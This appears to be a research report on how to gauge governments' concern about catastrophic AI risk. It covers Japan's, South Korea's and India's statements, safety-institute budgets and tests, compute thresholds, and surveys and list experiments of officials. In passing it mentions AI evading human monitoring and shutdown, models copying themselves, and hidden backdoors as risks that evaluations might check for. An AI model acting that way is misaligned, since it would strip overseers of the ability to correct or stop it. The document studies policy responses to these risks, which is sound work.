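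The December statement is also short, at fewer than 400 words, and seems to answer a particular question. The minister explained that the Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, so a member may have asked how people could challenge unfair decisions. If so, bias and exclusion were the natural examples to give. Reading the question would help more here than coding the answer more carefully.

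The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer dated 15 February, lists loss of control among the risks and repeats the recommendation for safeguards in sensitive sectors. The same bureau had left the subject out two months earlier, in December, and no major AI accident happened in between that would explain the change. The explainer is several pages long and follows the structure of the original, so the length and purpose of each text probably matter more than any policy of not mentioning loss of control.

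The explainer appeared just before India hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration referred to secure and trusted AI in general terms. India was evidently willing to name loss of control in its own material that week. The joint text may have left it out because dozens of other governments had to agree on the wording, or because India, as host, wanted the summit to be about access and development.

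Indian leaders have given the subject less attention. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but said that only humans hold the key to their shared future. This reassurance is slightly better evidence of low concern than silence would have been. However, Modi was co-chairing a summit meant to encourage the use of AI, and a worried leader might have offered the same reassurance there.

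In the week of the September 2026 call, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke to countries of the Global South. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* reports that he warned that AI must not create new divides and said he wanted it to remain "human-centric". He also wanted these countries to make sure that others didn't push their concerns aside. The call included a promise to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI, so the two stated positions are compatible.

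India may still have stayed out for reasons that had little to do with the danger. It has refused for decades to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because only some states are allowed to keep nuclear weapons. An institution that acts when AI passes a capability threshold could look like another way for leading countries to restrict latecomers. This is a guess about India's motive, and a foreign ministry statement about the call would be better evidence.

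Somebody with influence over Indian policy therefore considered loss of control important enough to list as a separate risk and propose safeguards, and the government published the result. The government was not simply unaware of the risk, but this doesn't show whether Modi or his senior ministers give it much thought, or whether anyone in the government thinks it could end in catastrophe.

### Japan: naming the risk and declining to sign

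Japan's domestic texts mostly use responsible-AI language. The 2025 AI law promotes research and use, and mentions crime, personal data leaks and copyright infringement as possible results of misuse. In December 2025, the cabinet adopted a plan to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 evaluation guide has ten headings, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and robustness. Another covers high-risk and unintended uses, which could include far more serious harm.

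Japan had already helped to produce a more alarming text for an international audience. In 2023 it chaired the G7 and led the Hiroshima AI Process, whose code of conduct includes weapons risks and models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks for developers to consider. Such models are routes to loss of control, although that phrase doesn't appear in the code. The code differs from Japan's AI law much as Singapore's speeches differ from its strategy, but the code and the law also have different dates and authors.

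The clearest statement by a Japanese leader came on 9 November 2026, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined the French-hosted meeting online. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026) reproduces her post from that night. She said she had told the meeting that the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks, and loss of control, were new national security challenges requiring international cooperation. She also promised to help create "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". A coder who treated responsible-AI language as the opposite of concern would have trouble classifying this post, which contains both.

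It is harder to tell how worried Takaichi is. She described the problem as already urgent for Japan, but it is unclear from the Japanese sentence whether she meant to include loss of control or only cyberattacks. ASCII.jp explains loss of control as AI evading human monitoring and shutdown, making it extremely difficult for people to regain control, but this is the publication's explanation and doesn't show what Takaichi meant.

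Takaichi's post allows a small comparison of audiences. She told Japanese readers that she had raised loss of control in her speech to foreign leaders and company executives at the meeting. She could have mentioned only cyberattacks if she had wanted to keep the subject from the public. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the post is her own account of the speech.

She also had a political reason to be seen taking part. *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*, a report by the Jiji news agency, notes that she had faced criticism for missing an evening video conference of G7 leaders on 2 October. The French meeting began at 10 p.m. Japanese time. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said that the invitation arrived late the previous week and that she attended because it was important to present Japan's views. The earlier criticism could explain why she attended, but she could have done so without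 mentioning loss of control.

Sources conflict on whether Japan then signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government's page lists Japan among the signatories. ASCII.jp reports that the Japanese government did not join, and elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Kihara announced a decision not to sign. Kihara is a better authority than the Dutch page because the decision was his own government's.

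Whoever compiled the Dutch list of signatories may have mistaken a list of participants for one. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), relying on a French statement, names the countries whose leaders took part in the meeting. Those countries and France are exactly the ones on the Dutch list. A researcher who relied on the Dutch page alone would record a commitment that Japan apparently never made, and checking the coding would not reveal the mistake.

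We can infer little about Japan's view of the danger from its refusal to sign the Paris Call, because Takaichi had named the danger hours earlier. The Call commits its signatories to strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, with independent evaluation. Kihara said that Japan shouldn't prejudge any particular approach at this stage and was still considering its response. Takaichi said that countries could pursue the shared goal of safety in different ways, including different forms of oversight, and should balance innovation with dealing with risk. In Entman's terms, Japan seems to have accepted the problem without committing to the remedy.

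This may also be why Japan didn't join the September call, which asks for mandatory testing and a possible international institution. Another possible reason is caution towards Washington, since Japan depends heavily on American technology and protection. The Jakarta Post reported that President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. But Australia, Canada and Germany, which are also American allies, signed the call.

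It is harder to tell whether Japan's position changed after July. On 17 June, before the incidents, G7 leaders held a working lunch on the "safe, rapid and efficient" introduction of AI, according to the Japanese prime minister's office (首相官邸, *Ｇ７エビアン・サミット*, 2026). The November meeting, also a gathering of leaders hosted by France, was about AI security. The move from adoption to security is noticeable, but France set the agenda both times. A transcript of what Takaichi said in June would be a much better basis for comparison than the lunch's title.

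Japan's prime minister is willing to describe loss of control as a security problem in public, so she is unlikely to be completely indifferent to it. She may regard it as a serious long-term danger or as one item in a briefing on cyber security. In November she said that Japan was reviewing its AI law. Domestic texts of this kind omitted loss of control in 2025. If the revised law or its accompanying documents discuss it, the subject will have moved from a leader's statement into those texts.

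### South Korea: a tiger cub and an AI powerhouse

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. It focuses mainly on industrial development, transparency, trust and the protection of people's rights. It also sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. These duties may reflect concern about advanced models in particular, but the law doesn't describe a catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

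South Korea's science ministry was more explicit when it launched the country's AI Safety Institute in November 2024, saying the institute would deal with risks from technical limitations, human misuse and potential loss of control over AI. South Korea had co-hosted the Seoul summit six months earlier, and the ministers' statement there had described models evading human oversight. The ministry's wording may reflect a settled concern, or officials may have recently picked it up from the summit. Either way, the ministry mentioned loss of control in a domestic announcement and not only with foreign partners.

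South Korea's President Lee Jae-myung has spoken very differently to two audiences. In September 2025 he chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI and borrowed a comparison from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for warning about extinction. Lee said today's AI was like a tiger cub that might grow into a beast that devours us or turn out to be as lovable as the tiger in a popular animated film. This remark is hard to classify under a strict codebook. The image of being devoured is plainly about losing control, and "us" could mean everyone, but Lee didn't specify how many people would be harmed, and he also described a good outcome.

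On 24 July 2026, President Lee hosted South Korean business figures and the heads of leading AI developers in San Francisco. AsiaOne's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026) describes the event as part of an effort to make the country a global AI powerhouse. This audience wanted to hear about investment and partnerships, so Lee would probably have given much the same speech whether or not he was worried about catastrophic AI risk.

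The two occasions differ in both audience and date, so either could explain why Lee's message changed. The dates make the audience a somewhat more likely explanation. If Lee had simply been responding to the evidence of danger, he should have sounded more alarmed in July 2026, the month of the OpenAI incident, than ten months earlier, but he sounded more optimistic. He might also have become less worried over those months, or included a caution in San Francisco that news reports left out.

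That summer, his officials were concerned about a different danger, losing access to powerful AI. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that on 31 August Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, pointed out that the United States had restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June. He warned that controls on the most advanced models could return at any time, and he wanted South Korea to keep building its own AI. A person can worry about losing access and also fear that the same systems will escape control, but a government that feels it is falling behind has a strong reason to talk about access.

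That priority could also explain why South Korea didn't sign the September call at launch, since a country trying to build its own advanced models may hesitate to endorse mandatory tests and capability thresholds. South Korea may equally have wanted more time, disliked the idea of a new institution or preferred not to irritate Washington. It had already endorsed stronger descriptions of the danger at Bletchley and Seoul, so unwillingness to acknowledge severe risk is one of the weaker explanations.

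South Korean official texts have mentioned loss of control since at least 2024, and the president is willing to use the frightening image of a tiger that might eat people when he thinks it suits the audience. The texts don't reveal whether he thinks a catastrophe is likely. A Security Council speech given after July 2026 could be compared with his 2025 speech, and his answer to a direct question in the National Assembly would show what he says when someone else chooses the subject.

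## Evidence from conduct, interviews and anonymous surveys

Spending on something that only a worried government would want is better evidence of concern than a sentence in a government's strategy. During the Berlin crisis, hostile Soviet actions affected White House assessments about twice as much as private threats did. But governments also spend on AI to attract business, stop hackers and keep up with their neighbours, so most actions that suggest alarm also have an ordinary explanation.

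### What makes an act a costly signal

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013), a study of how states judge their adversaries' intentions, gives the usual definition of a costly action: it uses up significant resources that the state can't recover, or it severely limits what the state can do later.

An expensive act is not necessarily evidence of concern. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that Japan has committed up to ¥1 trillion to a domestic AI model. A government that thought AI was harmless would still have good reasons to spend that money, such as relying less on American and Chinese technology. A costly signal of concern has to be an act that an unconcerned government would be unlikely to take.

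Suppose a safety institute costs 20 units. It brings some ordinary benefits, such as prestige and better cyber security. A concerned government values it at 10 units more than an unconcerned one does, because it might help prevent a catastrophe.

| Ordinary benefits | Unconcerned government | Concerned government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | Builds it (25 is more than 20) | Builds it (35 is more than 20) |
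| 15 | Doesn't build it | Builds it (25 is more than 20) |
| 5 | Doesn't build it | Doesn't build it (15 is less than 20) |

Building an institute is evidence of concern only when the ordinary benefits are 15, because then only worried governments build one. When the benefits are 25, every government builds one. When they are 5, even a worried government doesn't, perhaps because it can't hire the staff or doubts that an institute would change anything. To infer concern from conduct, a researcher therefore needs to know why an unconcerned government might act the same way and why a worried one might not.

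### Institute budgets and staff

Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a plan for strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute, compares it with the British and American institutes.

| | Japan | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 31, including people with a second post elsewhere | Over 200 in September 2025, of whom 90 were specialists | About 30 in 2024 |
| Staffing target | 60, then 100, eventually 200 | 300 | 80 |
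| Early budget | ¥380 million | £100 million (about ¥20 billion) | $10 million (about ¥1.5 billion) |

The Cabinet Office blames a shortage of money and people for the institute's limited work, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives the same explanation in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). Japan may therefore be more worried than these figures suggest. A committee of the ruling party asked the government to let the institute pay experts more than civil servants earn, which suggests that hiring was also a problem.

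Japan has since increased its spending, giving ¥8.8 billion to strengthening the institute in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, 23 times the earlier figure. In December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, like Britain's, and mentioned growing anxiety about AI safety. The Cabinet Office's roadmap plans a slower increase, to 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

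The reasons for the expansion are mostly ordinary. The Cabinet Office wants Japan to lead in making international rules. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reports that the draft national plan called for doubling the staff "immediately" and for dispelling the public's concerns about AI. Jiji Press's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* links a further call for expansion, in July 2026, to the growing danger of cyberattacks and the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Cyberattacks alone can lead a government to spend this much. Jiji Press's *Japan to Spend 10 B. Yen from Reserves for Cybersecurity* reports that in November, after a series of data breaches, Japan took about ¥10 billion from its reserves to spend on cyber security.

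Japan has also committed far more money to its domestic AI model. Chen reports ¥387.3 billion for fiscal 2026, which is 44 times the ¥8.8 billion for the institute. The ratio is better evidence of the government's priorities than of its fears, since building a model costs much more than testing one.

For the other three governments, the available figures date from the founding of their institutes and may be well out of date:

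- **Singapore** gave S$50 million in 2022 to the university research centre that it later designated as its AI Safety Institute. The money came before the extinction statement of 2023, and its purpose was research on digital trust.
- **South Korea** planned a staff of about 30 when it opened its institute in November 2024, inside an existing state research body.
- **India** approved about ₹10,372 crore for its national AI programme in 2024, of which about ₹20 crore, or 0.2 percent, was for safe and trusted AI. Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI Governance, 2025*, wrote in February 2026 that efforts to establish the country's AI Safety Institute were still under way.

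None of these sums is large enough to distinguish a worried government from one that wanted to join the international network of institutes. India's small share could reflect low concern or a belief that Indian researchers can do little about models built in California.

### What the institutes test for

An AI institute's tests can be better evidence of a government's concern about catastrophic risk than its budget, because an official who cares only about fraud or faulty products has little reason to test whether a model would resist being shut down.

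Japan's AI Safety Institute has so far concentrated on ordinary harms. In a summary from April 2026, it describes an evaluation tool meant to avoid both unsafe AI, which harms users and society and damages developers' reputations, and "safe but inconvenient AI", which drives users away and costs too much (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The Cabinet Office acknowledges that the institute has not checked models for deliberate malfunctions, hidden backdoors or attempts to manipulate people's thinking, and has produced only guides for companies.

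The Cabinet Office's roadmap goes further and includes plans to test whether AI can help make chemical or biological weapons, in the same line as tests for deepfakes and copyright infringement. It also lists the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, as something to prepare for. But it lists no test of whether a model copies itself or evades human control. The Cabinet Office wants other ministries to lend the institute 13 officials. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as health care and finance, and three would work on security.

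A worried government might still choose this programme, because Britain already tests the most advanced models and Japan could rely on its results while using its own small staff for Japanese-language problems. An unconcerned government might add weapons tests anyway, because AI companies expect a serious institute to have them. The ruling party's committee wanted developers around the world to ask the institute to evaluate their models before release, which would improve Japan's standing whether or not anyone feared a catastrophe.

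The Cabinet Office describes Singapore, South Korea and Canada as relying on practical guidance and the research community, whereas Britain and the United States build testing capacity inside government. If this description is accurate, a researcher who looked only for government tests could miss concern that Singapore or South Korea expressed by funding outside scientists.

### Legal duties triggered by training compute

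Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Such a threshold suggests that legislators are concerned about powerful models in particular.

South Korea is the only one of the four Asian governments with such a duty in law. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks and set up a system for handling safety incidents. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has suspended fines for at least the first year. South Korean companies had probably trained no model above the threshold when the law took effect. The duty therefore placed little burden on the government and almost none on its industry.

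South Korea may also have borrowed the number. President Biden's 2023 order used 10^26 for its reporting requirement, and Goswami and colleagues give 10^25 as the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk. A drafter who wanted a modern AI law could have copied the American figure without thinking about catastrophe. South Korea would give stronger evidence of concern if it lowered the threshold enough to cover its own leading companies, or kept enforcing the duty after they complained.

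India relies on self-regulation and voluntary disclosure, according to Goswami and colleagues. Japan's institute can't fine companies or approve their models, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, and Singapore has no general AI law. These countries have few or no frontier developers, so a threshold of 10^26 would apply mainly to foreign companies, over which a small market has little power. The absence of a threshold is therefore weak evidence of how worried these governments are.

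Repealing a duty can be equally ambiguous. The American reporting requirement ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. The new administration may have thought the danger was smaller, but it also opposed its predecessor's regulations in general.

### Emergency planning

To prepare for an AI system that nobody can stop, a ministry could decide who would order data centres to cut the power, keep a list of contacts at AI companies, and rehearse the decision once a year. This would cost much less than a safety institute but could be a better signal of concern, because an exercise that nobody hears about brings no prestige and attracts no investors. In the model above, its ordinary benefits are close to zero, so even a small cost would deter an unconcerned ministry.

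Japan has the beginnings of such a plan. The Cabinet Office proposes a joint system for responding to internationally serious AI incidents, involving the National Security Secretariat, the national cyber security office and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't specify what kind of incident the system is for. Cyberattacks are the obvious candidate, and a government worried only about hackers would want to involve the same organizations. If the first exercise simulated a model escaping its developer's control, that would be much stronger evidence of concern about advanced AI.

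The absence of a plan is weaker evidence. Many governments plan for the effects of emergencies, such as power cuts or mass casualties, and expect the same plans to work whatever the cause. Worried officials may also fail to get a plan adopted. In an anonymous survey described below, American national security practitioners said that no institutional mechanism existed for acting on a warning that people were losing control of AI, although most of them thought loss of control was a real possibility.

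Legislators sometimes try to make a government address AI risk. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 11 British MPs from three parties backed an amendment that would require a minister to report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligent AI. The House of Commons had not yet considered it. Until the government replies, the amendment is evidence about the MPs who backed it, not about the government.

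### Three renamed bodies

Since 2025, two national institutes and their international network have dropped "safety" from their names. If the word had reflected how concerned governments were, these bodies' work on severe risks should have declined too.

| | Britain | United States | International network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
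| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Date | 14 February 2025 | 3 June 2025 | Late 2025 |
| New emphasis | Cyber and chemical attacks, crime | Competitiveness and national security, including foreign AI | Measurement and evaluation |
| Later work | Tests of leading models, a fund for alignment research | Security tests, studies of foreign models | Workshops and meetings between institutes |

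The work of Britain's AI Security Institute only partly matched its new name. The Cabinet Office describes a shift from the transparency and reliability of models towards their use in attacks and crime, and the British government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But in July 2025, five months after the change, the British and Canadian institutes announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about ¥3 billion for research on keeping rapidly advancing AI under control and in line with human values. This research is much more closely related to the fear of losing control than work on bias is. The encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute* says that the institute also studied persuasion by chatbots and people's emotional use of them, topics that the word "security" hardly covers.

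The American institute's work matched its new name more closely. Its new tasks included checking AI from hostile countries for backdoors and measuring how widely people used foreign systems. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yet in April 2026 the Cabinet Office still listed agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release among the institute's roles.

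The Cabinet Office's staff figures don't show whether either institute grew or shrank after the change, because the British figure dates from seven months afterwards and the American one from the year before.

The network began at the Seoul summit, where leaders agreed to link their institutes, according to *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The United States led its launch, and Britain now coordinates it. A July 2026 presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists ten members, including Japan, Singapore and South Korea but not India. The activities in the presentation are technical workshops, bilateral meetings and directors' meetings, which would suit either the network's old name or its new one. The Cabinet Office's April plan still called it the network of AI safety institutes.

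Counting words would show a decline in all three cases, but only the American institute's work clearly shifted toward what its new name describes. Japan's institute wrote guides for companies while keeping "safety" in its name. Britain's dropped the word but funded research on controlling AI.

### Interviews

An interviewer, unlike a reader of official documents, can ask a minister what she thinks. But the people who agree to talk about AI catastrophe are probably more interested in it than those who decline. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the campaign group ControlAI describes meetings that it began holding with British legislators in September 2024. Of the first 140, 126 were with legislators and 14 with staff alone. Few of the people it met decide what the British government does. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 percent of the sample,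 members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent.

Officials' answers also depend on who is asking. As in the closed meetings discussed earlier, an official who wants invitations from a foreign safety researcher, or the researcher's contacts at AI companies, has a reason to sound worried. The official can do this without lying, by emphasising some real opinions over others.

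The interviewer is also liable to misjudge the answer. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents on how American and British leaders assessed the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. She found that leaders sometimes ignored costly actions and gave more weight to vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings. A campaigner who has seen a minister look frightened at a briefing will find it hard to give that memory less weight than a line in a budget.

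ControlAI partly avoids the problem of polite agreement by asking legislators to support a public statement about the risk. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts more than 110 British supporters. Signing exposes a politician to some ridicule, so it is better evidence of concern than agreeing in a meeting. But the UK's four legislatures have well over 1,500 members, and those who didn't sign may have been unworried, too busy or never asked. Ministers also have less freedom to sign, because they normally keep to the government's agreed position.

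Politicians can be franker in a quieter setting, even without an interviewer. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article published by the Office of Rep. Min, reports that members of an American congressional subcommittee held a low-key roundtable on AI in April 2026 and that the discussion turned existential. The members' worries varied widely. One feared that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, and another that AI might stop American forces from using lethal force. Someone who read only the headline, which mentions fears of "destruction", would probably overestimate how much of the meeting was about extinction.

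Interviewers can get better evidence by asking officials what worries them most about AI before mentioning catastrophe, and then asking for a decision that the worry changed. They can also interview former officials, and have a trade specialist ask some of the same questions as a safety researcher. They should report how many people refused, because 10 worried officials out of 12 invited are much stronger evidence than 10 out of 200.

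### Surveys of officials

Anonymous surveys give people fewer reasons to answer guardedly. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 American national security practitioners and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Some 87 percent of the respondents were serving or had served in the US government, and the median experience among them was ten years.

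| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median of 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher, and most put it lower |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority put it below 1% |
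| How high a risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said less than 1%, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit |

The first two answers are far apart, so many respondents evidently think people could lose control of AI without millions of deaths. This supports coding loss of control separately from catastrophe in government documents, because an official who warns about loss of control may think catastrophe quite unlikely.

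In the survey, 56 people gave concrete answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable. Of these, 61 percent put the risk at or above their acceptable level. That is about 34 people, or 31 percent of all respondents. The 61 percent includes people who put the risk in the same range as their limit, who made up 16 percent of the 56.

These answers may not represent other American officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and they acknowledge that people interested in AI policy may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, supported the work. If all 111 respondents answered the question about catastrophe, about 29 of them (26 percent) put the probability at 10 percent or higher. If everyone invited had answered, the share could have been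 anywhere from 8 percent (29 of 350) to 77 percent (268 of 350), depending on the other 239 people's views. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true figure could easily be well below 26 percent.

A survey's timing could also affect its results. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili points out that the survey opened just after the announcement of Claude Mythos and closed just before the Hugging Face incident became public. The same people might have given higher estimates a month later.

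Even so, the survey shows that official statements and practitioners' opinions can differ. In January 2026, the Pentagon wrote in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The survey's respondents leaned towards caution, and 47 percent of those with government experience had worked at the Pentagon. However, many respondents had left government, and the sample may not include anyone who approved the quoted sentence.

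Other recent studies of American policymakers don't fill the gap. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of the congressional staff it surveyed wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules, but a person could want that for the sake of child safety alone. RAND, in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 experts in early 2025 about measures against catastrophe, but they were specialists in AI and policy rather than a sample of officials. For *What Washington says about AGI*, one language model looked up every member of Congress and another scored their concern about existential risk. The scores are based on public statements, so they have the same weakness as other attempts to code what officials say.

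No published survey appears to have asked officials in India, Singapore, Japan or South Korea how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. A new survey should copy an existing question exactly, because surveys that define catastrophe differently could find different levels of concern among officials who agree completely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set the threshold at 10 million deaths, while an early Anthropic safety policy set it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticises such thresholds for lacking a clear justification.

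### Why other people's opinions are a poor substitute

Surveys of the public are much easier to find. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how they felt about advances in AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious" and 47 percent "concerned". Respondents could have been thinking of jobs, scams or extinction. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gives the preferences of 1,007 likely voters about AI regulation. Even a precise question about extinction would measure only voters' opinions, and ministers have different information and often different opinions.

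Frightened voters also give unconcerned politicians one more reason to borrow alarming words.

AI researchers know more about the technology than officials do, but their forecasts are not evidence that an official has read or believed them. A minister may trust an economic adviser who thinks the researchers are exaggerating.

### The list experiment

Some officials won't admit to an unusual opinion even in an anonymous survey, perhaps because they doubt that it is anonymous. A list experiment lets them express the opinion without revealing to anyone that they hold it.

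The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. Each person in the first group sees four ordinary statements, such as "My ministry should hire more software engineers", and reports only how many they agree with. People in the second group see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could kill a large part of humanity in my lifetime". Suppose the first group agrees with 1.80 statements on average and the second with 2.15. The only systematic difference between the groups is the extra statement, so about 35 percent of the second group must agree with it (2.15 − 1.80 = 0.35).

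This works only under certain conditions:

- The two groups are alike apart from chance, which random assignment ensures.
- The extra statement doesn't change how people respond to the other four. An official who has just read about mass death might see the other statements about AI differently.
- People count the sensitive statement honestly. Someone who agrees with all five would reveal everything by answering "five", so the ordinary statements should include some that few people accept together.

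The method needs a large sample because answers to the ordinary statements vary a lot. If the standard deviation in each group is one statement, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group.

| People in each group | Margin of error | Range around 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | ±37 points | 0% to 72% |
| 100 | ±28 points | 7% to 63% |
| 500 | ±12 points | 23% to 47% |
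| 770 | ±10 points | 25% to 45% |

A list experiment with 111 respondents, the number in the American survey, would reveal almost nothing. A margin of error of 10 percentage points would require about 1,540 respondents, compared with about 90 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

A third group could answer the sensitive question directly. If 20 percent of that group agreed and the list experiment estimated 35 percent, then 15 of every 35 worried officials, or 43 percent, would be hiding their worry. This would be a rare direct measurement of how often officials hold back, but the survey would need over 1,000 respondents to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

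The method can't be used on a cabinet, because twenty ministers are far too few and the resulting percentage wouldn't show what the prime minister thinks. It suits the thousands of civil servants who draft and clear documents. Their concern isn't the same as the government's, but knowing how often they conceal it would help researchers interpret what they write.

### Records requests, leaks and paired risk assessments

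Internal papers can show what officials wrote before anyone considered how the public would react. India, Japan and South Korea have laws that allow people to request government records, though only citizens can use India's. Singapore has no general law of this kind. A good request is for a narrow set of papers, such as ministries' comments on a draft AI strategy written between two dates. Requests for "everything about AI catastrophe" are easy to refuse and may miss papers that describe the risk in other words.

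If a ministry releases the full set of comments and none of them mentions severe risk, that is evidence that nobody removed a warning. If it withholds the papers on security grounds, they may concern AI catastrophe, military plans or the details of a computer network. A reply that no records exist is more informative than a refusal, provided the search was thorough.

Some frank papers are already public. The Cabinet Office wrote its April 2026 plan for a meeting of officials, and criticised the government's own institute more openly than it would in a national strategy. The 28-page plan covers cyberattacks, weapons and malfunctions, but never mentions extinction. This omission is slightly stronger evidence that officials were not worried about extinction than the same omission would be in a strategy written for investors. However, the officials were asked to plan staffing and tests, and may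 have left larger fears to the National Security Secretariat.

Leaks can expose documents that researchers could not get by request. However, leakers usually want to make a point, and alarming memos make better stories than dull ones. A leaked memo may also come from an analyst whom ministers ignored. Researchers should find out who received it and what they did next before treating it as the government's view.

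The most useful internal documents may be risk assessments that exist in both classified and public versions. Britain, for example, bases its public National Risk Register on a classified assessment. A researcher who obtained both for the same year could compare their entries on AI to see whether the public version gives lower death estimates or omits a scenario. The Strath report on hydrogen bombs and the later civil-defence booklet allowed only a rough comparison, because they were written eight years apart and for different purposes.

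Both versions may leave out an AI catastrophe because they cover only the next few years. Officials also classify details to hide weaknesses from enemies, a motive unrelated to keeping the public calm. Comparing other entries would help. If the public version gives nearly the same death estimates for pandemics as the classified one, the government is generally candid about mass death, and a missing AI scenario is better evidence that assessors didn't consider it serious.

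### Combining three pieces of evidence

In an invented example, a researcher initially thinks a government is as likely as not to be concerned about catastrophic AI risk. The government's AI strategy never mentions catastrophe, but its emergency planners rehearse a response to an AI system that nobody can shut down. In interviews, most of its recent technology ministers say they feared such an event while in office.

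| Evidence | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Likelihood ratio | Estimate so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent strategy | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |
| Emergency exercise | 30% | 6% | 5.0 | 79% |
| Former ministers' accounts | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 90% |

The estimate of 90 percent assumes the three pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the researcher learns that an ally paid for the exercise and regularly invites the former ministers to its conferences. Former ministers from an unconcerned government with such an ally might claim 40 percent of the time, instead of 20, that they had been worried. The likelihood ratio for their accounts then falls to 1.25, and the final estimate falls to 82 percent.

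The ally's money also makes the exercise weaker evidence of concern, because an unconcerned government would more readily hold an exercise that somebody else paid for. If 20 percent of unconcerned governments would hold one on those terms, the exercise's likelihood ratio drops from 5 to 1.5 and the final estimate to 58 percent. The researcher could test this by checking whether the government repeated the exercise with its own money after the ally stopped paying.
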